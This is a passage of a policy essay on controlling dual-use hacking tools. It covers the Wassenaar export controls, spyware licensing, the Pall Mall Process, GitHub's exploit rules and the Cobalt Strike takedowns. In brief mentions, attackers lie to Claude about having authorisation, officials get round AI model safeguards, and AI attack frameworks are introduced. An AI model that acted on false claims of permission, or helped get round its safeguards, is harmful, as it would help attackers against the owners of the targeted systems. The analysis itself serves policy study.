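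Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada. Almost the only exception was for exports to or for the US government, and the Bureau withdrew an existing exemption for mass-market software. It promised to look favourably on several groups, including most foreign subsidiaries of US companies, commercial partners in allied countries, and the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It would judge other applications case by case, taking human rights into account.

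There was also a presumption of refusal for any item that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a computer, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that has no fix. Governments have obvious reasons to keep both away from hostile buyers. But a flaw usually has no fix when a researcher first reports it to the manufacturer, so on a strict reading the most urgent reports were the most likely to be refused.

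The Bureau of Industry and Security expected to soften the rule's effect by issuing broad licences to some types of user, and it estimated that each application would take 58 minutes. It also asked the public whether the rule would harm legitimate research, and received almost 300 comments. Its *Information Security Controls* (2021) later grouped the main complaints into three: the controls described the wrong items and too many of them, they put a heavy licensing burden on legitimate business, and the control on technology could cripple research.

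Security companies such as Symantec and FireEye argued that the definition of intrusion software covered some of their own defensive products, because these also hook into a system and modify its code. Hinck also reports that the Bureau said any exploit sent abroad, or even to a foreign national, would potentially require a licence. Under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country (a *deemed export*). Two colleagues in the same US office might therefore have needed a licence to discuss an exploit if one of them was a foreign national. The Bureau published a long list of answers to common questions, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said the list created more confusion than it removed.

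The proposal never took effect, so no licences were refused under it. The documented harm comes from people who were wary of the Wassenaar text itself. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers demonstrated unknown flaws and the manufacturers then received the details. The company said it would be difficult to handle the import and export rules in time. In Britain a student left some exploits out of a published dissertation, citing the Wassenaar controls as one reason and the university's ethics rules as another. Both acted as a precaution, and two cases cannot show how much research was lost. They do show that an unclear rule can deter defenders before anyone enforces it, while people who already intend to break the law have no similar reason to hold back.

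### The renegotiation and the 2017 text

The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal in response to the comments. After further criticism, including a rebuke from the House oversight committee, it met with other agencies to revise the American approach. In March 2016 Penny Pritzker, the Commerce Secretary, announced that the United States would try to remove the intrusion software controls altogether. Hinck reports that the American delegation, which now included technical experts from the security industry, failed that December to persuade the other 40 members even to narrow the language. The delegation persuaded them to do so a year later.

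The members kept the definition of intrusion software but changed the controls that refer to it. The 2013 text covered systems for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software, while the new text covers systems for its "generation, command and control, or delivery". Many defensive programs communicate with malicious code, for instance to study how a captured sample behaves, but far fewer direct it on someone else's machine. The Bureau and Hinck both date the change to December 2017, but Wassenaar Arrangement slides on its list changes from 2012 to 2016 already use the new phrase, so members may have agreed on it earlier.

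A second change excludes programs that only install updates, and do so with the authorisation of the system's owner or administrator. Without this exclusion, the controls could have covered ordinary updaters, which also deliver outside instructions to a computer.

Researchers gained most from the exclusions for *vulnerability disclosure* and *cyber incident response*. Under the US definitions, vulnerability disclosure means identifying or reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for remedying it or coordinating the remedy. The Texan researcher can now send the explanation to the router's manufacturer without a licence.

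These exclusions favour defenders because they depend on the recipient's job rather than the code's function. The person responsible for repairing a router is seldom the one attacking it, so the exclusions free a large amount of defensive work and give attackers little. However, they apply only to technology, not to finished command-and-control software, so a tester's console is still controlled. They may also not cover two researchers who compare private exploit techniques without a particular flaw to fix. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who advised the American delegation, welcomed the changes as fixes for the problems the industry had raised. Hinck was more cautious because the broad definition might still include legitimate tools that are not used for disclosure or incident response.

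### The licence exception for cybersecurity exports

The United States finally adopted the controls in October 2021. The rule took effect on 7 March 2022 after a 45-day delay, according to *New BIS License Type C64* (2022). It came with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets a company export a controlled item without applying for a licence if the sale meets certain conditions. There are four kinds of condition, shown here as the Bureau first published them.

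| Condition | What the exception allows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Command-and-control systems, the related software and technology, and some network surveillance products | Items that also fall under certain encryption or eavesdropping controls, which have their own rules |
| Destination | Most countries | Those under the tightest US restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea |
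| End user | Most users in countries outside the groups that US rules treat as a concern | Governments in any of those groups, and private users in countries such as China, with some exemptions |
| End use | Authorised work | Any export where the seller knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a system without its owner's authorisation |

Under the exemptions for end users, banks, insurers, civilian hospitals and foreign subsidiaries of US companies can receive intrusion-related items even in China. Other private recipients there can receive them for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. A private company in Israel can generally use the exception, but an Israeli government agency can use it only for a few categories of work, such as incident response by the national computer emergency team.

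This comes much closer to differential restriction than the 2015 proposal did. A penetration-testing company can sell to a hospital in Munich without a licence but needs one to sell to a Chinese ministry. But country and employer are crude indicators of a buyer's purpose. An independent researcher in China may be defending Chinese computers, and a criminal may run a registered company in a friendly country.

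The end-use condition comes closest to addressing what makes an attack wrong, which is that the system's owner hasn't permitted it. But the condition depends on what the seller knows, and a customer can lie about having permission, as the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign lied to Claude. A seller who gets a plausible answer and sees no warning signs has no reason to refuse.

The Bureau expected the rule to cost very little. It predicted 170 additional licence applications a year, at 29.6 minutes each and $30 an hour, for a total of $2,520. It also estimated that about 1,010 shipments under the new categories would qualify for the exception and that 50 would need a licence. The $2,520 covers only the time spent filling in applications. It leaves out the work a company must do before relying on the exception, which includes classifying its product, identifying the customer and deciding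 whether the customer counts as part of a government. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) calls the exception "highly fact-specific" and useful only for a narrow subset of exports. The law firm earns money by advising on such rules, but its point about the facts is hard to dispute. A large security vendor can employ someone to establish those facts, but an independent researcher may decide not to send the file.

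### What licensing did to spyware vendors

Supporters of the controls were thinking of commercial spyware sales, a different trade from the one that researchers were worried about. A spyware company signs a contract with a government, trains the operators and supplies new exploits when phone makers block the old ones. It knows its customer, and the customer still depends on it after the sale. In these respects, selling spyware is more like selling synthetic DNA than distributing free software, and a licensing office has an opportunity to intervene.

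Several governments have used export licensing rules against spyware makers. In 2012, before the Wassenaar addition, Britain told Gamma, which made the spyware FinSpy, that it needed an export licence because the product used controlled encryption. Italy had given Hacking Team a general export licence that covered many countries. In July 2015 an intruder published the company's internal files, which exposed customers in countries with poor human rights records. The Italian government revoked the licence in 2016, and Hacking Team then had to seek approval for individual sales outside the EU. In 2023, after the FinFisher companies that had taken over FinSpy became insolvent, German prosecutors charged four of their former managers with selling surveillance software to Turkey without a licence.

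In these cases, licensing let Italy veto individual sales and gave German prosecutors a crime to charge. The European rules also provide grounds for refusal that Wassenaar does not. Bromley and Brockmann explain that EU states must refuse a licence for exports to another country's armed or security forces if there is a clear risk that the item might be used for internal repression. Wassenaar recommends that members consider human rights when they export conventional weapons but makes no such recommendation for dual-use items.

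The vendors' decline is weaker evidence than it may look. Italy acted against Hacking Team only after the leak, which would have damaged the company's business even without Italy's action. The company's technology did not disappear either. A new owner took over in 2019 and renamed the company Memento Labs, and in 2025 the security company Kaspersky reported finding Memento's spyware in use.

### Whether abuse fell

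SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute where Bromley and Brockmann work, judges that export controls and sanctions "have yielded significant results" against the spread and misuse of spyware. Its specialists have followed the subject closely, but their assessment covers licensing and sanctions on particular companies together, so it does not show what licensing achieved alone.

Licensing records cannot settle the matter either. A refusal shows that one company lost one sale, but not whether fewer dissidents had spyware on their phones as a result. Knowing that would also require finding out whether the buyer went to another supplier, which a buyer in this market has little reason to disclose. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that, according to UK intelligence, about 100 countries have acquired commercial intrusion tools. Export controls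 have therefore not kept the tools to a small group of states, but this does not prove the controls failed, because more countries might have bought such tools without them.

Governments have approved some spyware sales. Greece licensed Intellexa to export its Predator spyware to Madagascar, a country with a record of political repression. A licence gives such a sale legal standing it would otherwise lack. Governments that regard spyware vendors as useful to their own police, or as successful exporters, have little incentive to refuse one.

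The lists also have gaps. Bromley and Brockmann describe reports of companies exporting phone-forensics tools that fall just outside the technical descriptions and so need no licence. The EU added a *catch-all control* for such cases in 2021. It lets officials require a licence for an unlisted surveillance product if the buyer may intend to use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. SIPRI has described use of this power as limited.

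Licensing has disrupted particular companies, and probably some customers, but it has not been shown to reduce abuse overall. The evidence of a burden on defenders is stronger for the 2015 proposal than for the rules that replaced it. If the current rules block a larger share of use by repressive governments than by researchers, it is because spyware vendors sell complete products to known customers, whereas little agent tooling is distributed that way.

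### Published software and an open-source MCP server

The controls have never applied to software in the public domain, which means software available without restrictions on its further distribution. The General Software Note in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2015) exempts it. US regulations similarly exempt published software and technology, and posting code on a website that anyone can visit normally counts as publishing it.

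The intrusion controls probably do not apply to an MCP server for security testing that only runs a port scanner, because a scanner does not hide from monitoring or direct code on the machines it contacts. If the developer adds tools that build an exploit, deliver it to a target and send commands to the compromised machine, the server could count as software for the generation, delivery, and command and control of intrusion software, which is a controlled item. Whether the developer needs a licence depends mostly on how they share the server with other people.

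| What a US developer does with the server | Likely result under the 2021 rule |
|---|---|
| Posts all the code in a public repository, free to copy | No licence, whoever downloads it |
| Emails an unpublished version to a private tester in Germany | No licence, if the exception's conditions are met |
| Sells a private version to a hospital in China | No licence, on the same conditions |
| Sells a private version to a Chinese ministry | Licence required |

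The example leaves out other laws. Separate conditions apply to some published encryption software, for instance, and a developer who knowingly helps with a break-in can commit a crime without exporting anything.

The first row matters most for agent tooling. Once the code is public, anyone can download it, including the ministry in the last row, so the blocked share, *k*, is zero for everyone. The paid version is still controlled, but a buyer who can't get it can use the free one. The share of blocked users who find a substitute, *s*, will therefore be high wherever the free version works as well as the paid one.

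The exemption also places a heavier burden on more careful developers. A developer who shares the server only with people they have vetted is restricting its distribution and may lose the exemption, whereas one who releases it publicly keeps it. Erasmus Medical Center faced the same problem in the Dutch licence case over bird flu research.

Still, there are sound reasons to exempt published software. Defenders learn from public tools and use them to test their own systems, and a government cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Ending the exemption would require licences for conversations that are open to everyone, including attackers, who would ignore the requirement. An export authority that wants to restrict public agent tools would do better to look for another control point.

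### The Pall Mall Process

Since 2024 the main diplomatic effort on commercial hacking tools has been the Pall Mall Process, led by Britain and France. It covers spyware, hacking for hire, and the trade in vulnerabilities and exploits. The founding declaration, the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process* (2024), accepts that states and companies have a legitimate need for such tools but raises concerns about their spread and irresponsible use.

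In April 2025, participants in the Pall Mall Process adopted a code for governments, the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025). The code is voluntary and not legally binding. Bromley and Brockmann list 27 states that have endorsed it, including the United States. They report that supporters should apply export controls to intrusion tools where they can and look for ways to update the international control lists. Israel and India, where important vendors operate, do not take part in the process.

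A second set of guidelines, this time for companies, followed on 11 November 2026. Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*, reports that 14 governments endorsed them at a conference attended by 43 countries. Under the guidelines, companies that develop, sell or finance intrusion tools should vet their customers, build in safeguards against misuse, watch for abuse, and stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. The guidelines carry no penalties, and any pressure to follow them is likely to come from governments that buy the tools or license their export.

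Rights groups wanted more, and Access Now had asked for mandatory kill switches that would let a vendor disable its product after a sale, according to *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026). A kill switch would be valuable in this trade because it would give the vendor some control over copies it had already sold, but if the software were open source, the customer could delete the switch.

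Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a law professor and former UN human rights investigator, makes a more basic objection. She told Panagiotopoulos that the process anticipates and even encourages further use of spyware. Defenders of the process can answer that governments will buy these tools anyway and that some shared standards are better than none. That answer depends on governments changing their behaviour. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026), from a coalition of technology companies, found little evidence that signatories of the 2025 code had done so. It counted seven signatories where spyware companies or their infrastructure were still present. A company's presence does not prove misconduct, and the code was still new, but nobody systematically tracks whether governments are implementing it.

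The process also focuses on commercial tools. An analysis in Lawfare recommended extending it to noncommercial tools and those that states develop themselves. For now, it covers companies that sell attack platforms to governments but largely excludes volunteers who publish similar agent frameworks for free. Artificial intelligence was a major topic at the November conference, but the resulting guidelines rely on vendors knowing their customers.

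The US government had meanwhile applied export controls to AI models themselves. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department blocked foreign access to both (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards, and a senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to those concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic then disabled both models for every customer (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). No export authority could have withdrawn a published MCP server so completely, but American defenders also lost access to the models, even though the order was aimed at foreign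 users.

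## GitHub's rules on exploit code

Published code is exempt from export controls, but the company that hosts it can still take it down. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a site where developers store and share code, including port scanners, exploits and open-source AI attack frameworks. Its policy since 2021 has been to allow dual-use material and restrict it only when attackers use GitHub itself to deliver an attack. This leaves defenders with good access to tools but does little to keep the same tools from attackers. Outsiders often cannot tell whether GitHub follows the policy.

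### The ProxyLogon removal

In early March 2021 Microsoft disclosed and patched the ProxyLogon flaws in Exchange, its email server software. Chinese state-linked hackers were already using them to break into servers around the world. About a week later the researcher Nguyen Jang worked out the flaws from the patches and posted on GitHub a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that shows a vulnerability can be used. The exploit stayed up for six hours, according to The Record's *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting policy in light of recent scandal* (2021).

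CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher’s Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate* includes GitHub's explanation for the removal. The company had received reports that the code targeted a recently disclosed vulnerability that attackers were actively exploiting, and its rules banned "active" exploits. It accepted that exploit code has educational and research value but wanted to balance that against everyone else's safety. The state-linked groups evidently had working exploits already, but analysts worried that other attackers might use Nguyen's code instead of writing their own.

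Nguyen said publication would prompt organisations to patch. Katie Moussouris, who had helped renegotiate the Wassenaar controls, agreed that a public exploit can be the incentive they need. Other analysts replied that some small organisations lack the resources to patch quickly. Matt Graeber of the security company Red Canary urged researchers to keep exploits private and publish defensive advice based on them.

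The security company Tenable argued in *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* that the removal hurt defenders rather than attackers, because defenders lost the chance to study the exploit while attackers shared it on underground forums. Tenable gave no figures for either group, so it did not show that the removal affected defenders more. But a day after the removal, another researcher pointed out that the code was still online elsewhere, and GitHub later let Nguyen and others upload it again.

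Some critics suspected that GitHub had removed the exploit only because it targeted a Microsoft product. Other experts replied, according to SecurityWeek, that GitHub had also removed exploits for other companies' products. That weakens the accusation, though it doesn't show that GitHub treated all vendors equally.

### The first draft and its critics

GitHub proposed new rules on 29 April 2021 and asked for comments until 1 June. The draft banned malware and exploits "in support of ongoing and active attacks that are causing harm". GitHub would generally leave research exploits alone, but it could restrict them if it received reports of active abuse.

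Most respondents disliked the draft. The phrase "in support of" could refer to the author's intent or to what a stranger later did with the code. Robert Graham of Errata Security said that hackers' attacks already downloaded his code automatically, which technically put him in breach. Jason Lang of TrustedSec, a security consultancy, thought the wording might even cover Metasploit, a widely used open-source collection of exploits for penetration testing. Others saw no need for new powers, because users could already report blatantly malicious code and any exploit GitHub removed would soon reappear on another site.

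GitHub adopted a revised policy in June. Its *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* lists the main changes, including explicit permission for dual-use content, narrower conditions for intervention, and a right of appeal. Tenable had called a late draft a good start but wanted GitHub to give up any power to restrict dual-use content.

### The policy now in force

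The current policy, as GitHub publishes it, has seven main parts that apply to code repositories.

| Part | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Ban on attacks | Nobody may use GitHub in direct support of an unlawful attack that causes technical harm, for example by delivering malicious programs or running command-and-control servers |
| Dual-use content | Users may post material for research into vulnerabilities, malware or exploits, and GitHub assumes good intent |
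| Exception | In rare cases of very widespread abuse, GitHub may restrict the specific copy that an ongoing attack is using the site to deliver |
| Method | GitHub usually requires a login, and disables or removes content only as a last resort |
| Duration | Restrictions are temporary where feasible, and their purpose is not to purge the content or its copies for good |
| Owner's rights | GitHub contacts the owner where possible, and the owner can appeal |
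| Advice to owners | Owners should label harmful content and give a contact for abuse complaints, but neither step is compulsory |

The exception covers only attacks that use GitHub as a *content delivery network*, a service that supplies files to many computers on demand. Suppose a criminal's program breaks into one server, downloads a public exploit from GitHub and uses it against the next server. If the abuse is very widespread, GitHub can restrict that copy. If the criminal had saved the exploit and distributed it from another machine, the exception would not apply, however many servers it attacked. GitHub's stated reason for the ProxyLogon removal, that attackers were exploiting the vulnerability, would no longer justify removing an exploit on its own.

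Requiring a login is a modest differential restriction. It blocks programs that fetch the file anonymously from a fixed address, but researchers can still sign in and download it. The blocked share, *k*, is therefore high for automated attacks and close to zero for defenders. Attackers can move the file to another host, but programs they have already released may still request it from the old address. The login does not stop someone who signs in, downloads the exploit and uses it elsewhere.

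Nguyen's exploit was a *gist*, a piece of code shared outside a full repository. GitHub gives gists as an example of content it can't put behind a login, so it could still remove the same post completely today, but only if attackers were downloading it from GitHub on a very large scale.

Parts of the policy remain vague. GitHub sets no number for "very widespread". Its definition of technical harm covers downtime, denial of service, physical damage, overuse of resources and data loss. It does not mention data theft, the usual aim of espionage, although GitHub may count theft as data loss. The definition applies only where there was "no implicit or explicit dual-use purpose prior to the abuse occurring". This seems to answer Graham's complaint, since a tool with a legitimate use would not become prohibited merely because someone abused it.

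### Why npm is different

GitHub also owns npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The policy treats npm as a platform "used primarily for installation and run-time use of code", not as a place for research.

People who open an exploit's repository can read the code before deciding whether to run it. When developers install an npm package, the installer also fetches the package's dependencies and can run setup scripts, and developers rarely read all of that code. An exploit in a popular package could run on thousands of machines whose owners had never heard of it. Hosts typically take malicious packages down, and in 2022 GitHub began publishing advisories about them so that affected projects receive an alert (GitHub, 2022). GitHub does not say which dual-use packages it would refuse on npm, so publishers there know only that they can't count on the allowance for research.

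Registries where agents get tools are closer to npm than to a code archive, because an agent may find, install and run a tool before a person has read it. By GitHub's reasoning, the operators of such a registry should not assume that a dangerous file is there for study. Protections for npm users, such as delaying the installation of new packages or filtering downloads through a firewall, could also help agents. Requiring a login would help less, because an agent often works with its user's credentials and could sign in automatically.

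But the npm rule is mainly meant to protect the person who installs a package. That justifies keeping out malicious tools, but not refusing a network scanner that works as described. A registry could require the user's approval before an agent installs one, which would prevent accidents but not hinder a user who intends to attack.

### How GitHub has applied the policy

In early April 2026 a researcher using the name Nightmare-Eclipse released BlueHammer, an exploit for an unpatched Windows flaw, without warning Microsoft. Five more Windows exploits followed within about six weeks. GitHub closed the researcher's account around 23 May, and its rival GitLab, where the researcher had put copies, suspended the replacement account on 26 May, according to Cyber Security News' *GitLab Suspends Windows Exploit Researcher Nightmare-Eclipse After GitHub Ban* (2026).

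GitHub had not specified its reasons when Tom's Hardware reported the ban in *Microsoft's GitHub bans security researcher who posted zero-day Windows exploits*. Microsoft had condemned one of the releases for bypassing coordinated disclosure, the practice of giving a vendor time to fix a flaw before publishing it (Windows Report, *Researcher Accuses Microsoft of GitHub Ban After Windows Exploit Releases*). GitHub's exploit policy does not require coordinated disclosure, so this complaint would not justify a ban under it. GitLab's decision suggests that a host without Microsoft's interest in Windows could also object to the account, but it does not explain why GitHub acted.

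The bans did not stop the releases. *Nightmare Eclipse banned from GitHub and GitLab, vows July 14 attack* (Notebookcheck, 2026) reported that the researcher had moved to a personal blog. The researcher published another exploit in September, and by then their identity was public. *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity* (Kovacs, 2026) names Abdelhamid Naceri, a former employee of Microsoft Germany.

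In October 2026 GitHub removed vx-underground's archive of malware source code. The group, which collects malware and research papers about it, started in 2019, and several web hosts dropped it that August, according to Red Hot Cyber. It later advertised about 35 million malware samples, as reported in The Record's *How vx-underground is building a hacker's dream library*. The GitHub archive dated from October 2020. At the end of 2024 the software index Ecosyste.ms listed it at nearly two gigabytes, with 1,836 *forks*, copies made by other users under their own accounts.

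The policy appears to allow an archive like this, because GitHub explicitly permits content for research into malware. Permanent removal would be hard to reconcile with the clause on temporary restrictions, unless GitHub acted under a different rule. It is unclear which rule GitHub applied, whether it warned the group, whether the removal is permanent and what happened to the forks. In its *2022 Transparency Report* (2023), GitHub commits to posting every copyright and government takedown request it processes. It makes no similar promise to publish each decision under its own abuse rules, so outsiders have no comparable record of those decisions. The removal probably has little practical effect on attackers or defenders, since earlier downloads still work and vx-underground's *MalwareSourceCode* page directed readers to samples on the group's own site.

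Less prominent researchers have also lost access without a clear reason. Indicator spoke to three people whose accounts GitHub had hidden from public view without warning. One was Roelof Temmingh, creator of the investigation platform Maltego, who had been compiling a list of links to research tools. In the forum post *surviving GITHUB, MICROSOFT, and ANATEL repression without a cent (1/2)*, a researcher in Brazil describes a suspension in June 2026 and blames it on an automated filter that targets accounts publishing exploits. GitHub's support staff had instead cited a campaign of account hijacking, and the post does not establish which explanation is right.

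Meanwhile, plain malware can stay online for weeks. Orchid (2026), in *How I found 10,000 GitHub repositories distributing Trojan malware*, reported two repositories that copied real projects and added links to malicious files. GitHub took about six weeks to remove them. Cimpanu (2026), in *GitHub is starting to have a real malware problem*, says this kind of disguise is increasingly common. These cases show that enforcement can fail defenders even when the policy favours them, though they don't show how often GitHub makes mistakes.

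### Whether public exploits help attackers more

Comparing flaws that have public exploits with flaws that don't can mislead researchers about how publishing exploit code affects attacks and patching. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) found public exploits for 43.8% of code-injection flaws but only 10.3% of out-of-bounds reads, a type of memory error. The types with the most public exploits tended to be easy to exploit and severe in effect, so attackers would probably have favoured them anyway. Ideally, a researcher would take similar vulnerabilities and publish exploits for a random half of them, but nobody can run that experiment responsibly.

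Several studies find that publishing information about flaws brings attacks forward or increases them. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) examined 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure and found that attacks rose by up to five orders of magnitude afterwards. The sample is small and limited to flaws already under attack. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) used security alerts to compare full public disclosure with more limited disclosure. After full disclosure, attacks started sooner and reached more targets, but their total volume did not change. This study comes closer to measuring the effect of publishing exploit code, although full disclosure does not always include a working exploit.

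*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) seems to suggest the opposite. A group of large US technology firms more than doubled their vulnerability disclosures, relative to Chinese firms, after gaining early access to a powerful AI model. The share of their disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%, and the number exploited did not rise. But these firms were finding more flaws in their own software and fixing them at the usual speed, which is very different from a stranger posting a working exploit while thousands of servers remain unpatched.

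The results also differ because the studies measure different things. Suppose attackers use one flaw in every hundred, and disclosure makes attacks on that flaw a thousand times more frequent. Bilge and Dumitras would detect the increase in attacks, but a measure like Mosk's would not, because the share of flaws under attack is still 1%.

Errors in dating can matter just as much. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) reports that an early version of its data recorded 2,225 published exploits as attacks, 40% of all the attack records. After the correction, the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure fell from 458 to 86. Treating publication as evidence of attack will make the two appear closely linked, whatever attackers do.

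There is less evidence on patching. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) estimated that disclosure made a vendor almost two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. That supports publication when a vendor is slow. But Microsoft had already patched ProxyLogon, and Nguyen argued that a public exploit would make customers install the patch. Neither this study nor Mosk's measures installation, so that argument remains plausible but untested.

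A host's power to slow attackers is also limited because patches reveal flaws. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 vulnerabilities with fixes on GitHub and found that 97.1% of the fixes were public before the vulnerability was disclosed, by a median of 18 days. The sample covers only flaws with a retrievable GitHub patch, which excludes most commercial software, but Nguyen's work on Exchange shows that skilled people can also work out a flaw from a commercial patch. *PoCEvolve* also presents an automated method for turning patches into exploits. As such methods improve, more attackers will be able to replace an exploit that GitHub has removed.

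Removal therefore probably affects less skilled attackers most. *Attributing Hacks* (2016) describes how skilled hackers who attack websites typically keep an exploit private until they run short of targets, then sell or publish it, after which less skilled attackers follow with a second wave. A short delay could give defenders time to patch before that second wave. Mitra and Ransbotham's finding about timing supports such a delay more than permanent removal, but GitHub's policy does not provide for one. Its exception lets GitHub act only once abuse is very widespread.

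## Cobalt Strike and open-source AI attack frameworks

GitHub's policy deals with tools that their authors have already published, but an author can also keep a tool private and decide who gets it. The American company Fortra does this with Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for simulating attacks, which it sells only to customers it has vetted. The developers of HexStrike AI, Villager and CyberStrikeAI, which connect AI models to security tools, released them free to anyone. Criminals obtained Cobalt Strike anyway, but Fortra could pursue the stolen copies with little disruption to its customers. The developers of the free frameworks have no comparable way to single out attackers' copies.

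### How Fortra vets its customers

Cobalt Strike dates from 2012, and Fortra bought it in 2020, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. It is intended for red teams, the security staff or consultants who imitate an intruder with the client's permission. They use it after getting inside a network to see how far a real attacker could get and whether anyone would notice.

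Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) calls Fortra's vetting of buyers stringent and says they must comply with usage restrictions and export controls, but it does not describe the checks. The checks presumably cover the buyer's country, employer and purpose, which a seller must establish before using the US licence exception.

An established testing company can easily answer a vendor's vetting questions. An independent researcher with no employer to confirm the work may find it harder, and may not be able to afford a commercial licence. Selling only to vetted customers therefore excludes some defenders as well as criminals, and those defenders have the most to gain from free tools.

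### The spread of cracked copies

Fortra can choose who buys Cobalt Strike, but it cannot control every copy after the sale. Criminals stole and altered older versions, and The Record reports that others downloaded these "cracked" copies from illegal marketplaces. A single leaked copy can supply any number of people, so vetting customers achieves little if a thief gets the program from even one of them.

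Microsoft saw ransomware gangs use cracked copies of Cobalt Strike to deploy Conti and LockBit. It also saw groups acting in the interests of Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran use cracked copies. All of these groups would presumably have failed Fortra's vetting. Microsoft linked the ransomware families involved to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

One of the worst attacks hit Ireland's health service in 2021. By the time the attackers demanded a ransom, they had hijacked more than 80% of its IT system and forced an organisation of over 100,000 people offline. Microsoft estimates that hackers used cracked copies of Cobalt Strike to try to infect about 1.5 million devices in two years. That figure includes failed attempts, so they may have infected far fewer.

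Cracked copies were usually out of date, and Fortra changed newer versions to defeat the methods that criminals had used on earlier ones. But ransomware gangs evidently found the old versions good enough.

### The court order and the police operation

On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share security information, to disrupt the servers that criminals used with cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. The three could notify internet providers and national response teams, which would help take the servers offline and cut the attackers off from the computers they had infected. The case included a copyright claim because the criminals had altered and used Microsoft's and Fortra's code without permission.

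Copyright let the companies act against cracked copies and leave licensed ones alone, even though both may perform the same operations, because only the cracked copies infringe. An attacker could lose a server in the takedowns, but barring a mistake, paying customers were unaffected. The blocked share, *k*, was therefore close to zero for licensed defenders and potentially high for attackers. The author of an open-source tool can't draw this distinction, because the licence lets everyone copy it.

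The police followed in July 2024 with Operation Morpheus, the result of a three-year investigation. Britain's National Crime Agency led it, with support from six other countries, and Europol coordinated the international work. According to Fortra, the investigators flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and 593 of them (86%) went offline.

A takedown removes a server but not the attacker's copy of the program, so the attacker can rent another server and start again. Microsoft expected criminals to try this when it announced the court order. Fortra therefore sends repeated notices to hosting companies, has automated part of the process, and keeps watching sites that complied in case the copies reappear.

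Early in 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike observed in use had fallen by 80% in two years. Fortra and its partners had seized more than 200 malicious domains. The average time between detecting a copy and taking it down was less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

These are Fortra's own figures, and it gives no starting number or explanation of how it counted. The company has a commercial interest in showing that its product is under control, and some of the fall could reflect criminals hiding their servers better. But Fortra sees more of this problem than almost anyone else, and better hiding is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

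### Whether attackers stopped or changed tools

An 80% fall in unauthorised copies would do little to protect hospitals if the attackers had all switched to another program. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company's annual review, found that Cobalt Strike was still the leading offensive security tool in 2024, with two-thirds of control servers. The next review, Recorded Future (2026), found that it still led in 2025, but that its share was declining as use of tools such as RedGuard, Ligolo and Supershell grew.

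The first of these findings is hard to reconcile with Fortra's. If the number of servers running other tools had stayed constant, an 80% fall in Cobalt Strike servers would have left it with two-thirds of the total only if it had started with about 91%. The discrepancy more likely arose because Recorded Future counted servers and Fortra counted unauthorised copies, and one copy can run on many servers.

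The change is clearer in 2026. Sliver is a free, open-source program that does much the same job as Cobalt Strike. *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2026* (2026), from Spamhaus, which tracks spam and malware, reports that Sliver rose by 58% and overtook Cobalt Strike as the program behind the most botnet control servers. The total number of these servers fell by 30% over the same period, to 14,952.

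Sliver's rise suggests that some attackers switched to it, but server counts cannot show whether any particular group changed tools. The total count also fell, so some attackers may have stopped or moved to servers that Spamhaus does not detect.

The crackdown would have been worthwhile even if most of the criminals it blocked had switched to other tools. Suppose it blocked 80% of criminal use and three-quarters of the blocked users found another tool. It would then have prevented 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% of criminal use and almost none of the use by licensed testers. That is a differential restriction, though a much smaller one than the 80% figure suggests. The calculation also leaves out the effect on detection. Security teams have spent years learning to recognise Cobalt Strike on their networks, and some of that practice becomes less useful when attackers move to less familiar tools.

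### How the AI frameworks link models to tools

A person using Cobalt Strike directs the intrusion, whereas an AI attack framework lets a model do much of that work. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers several such frameworks.

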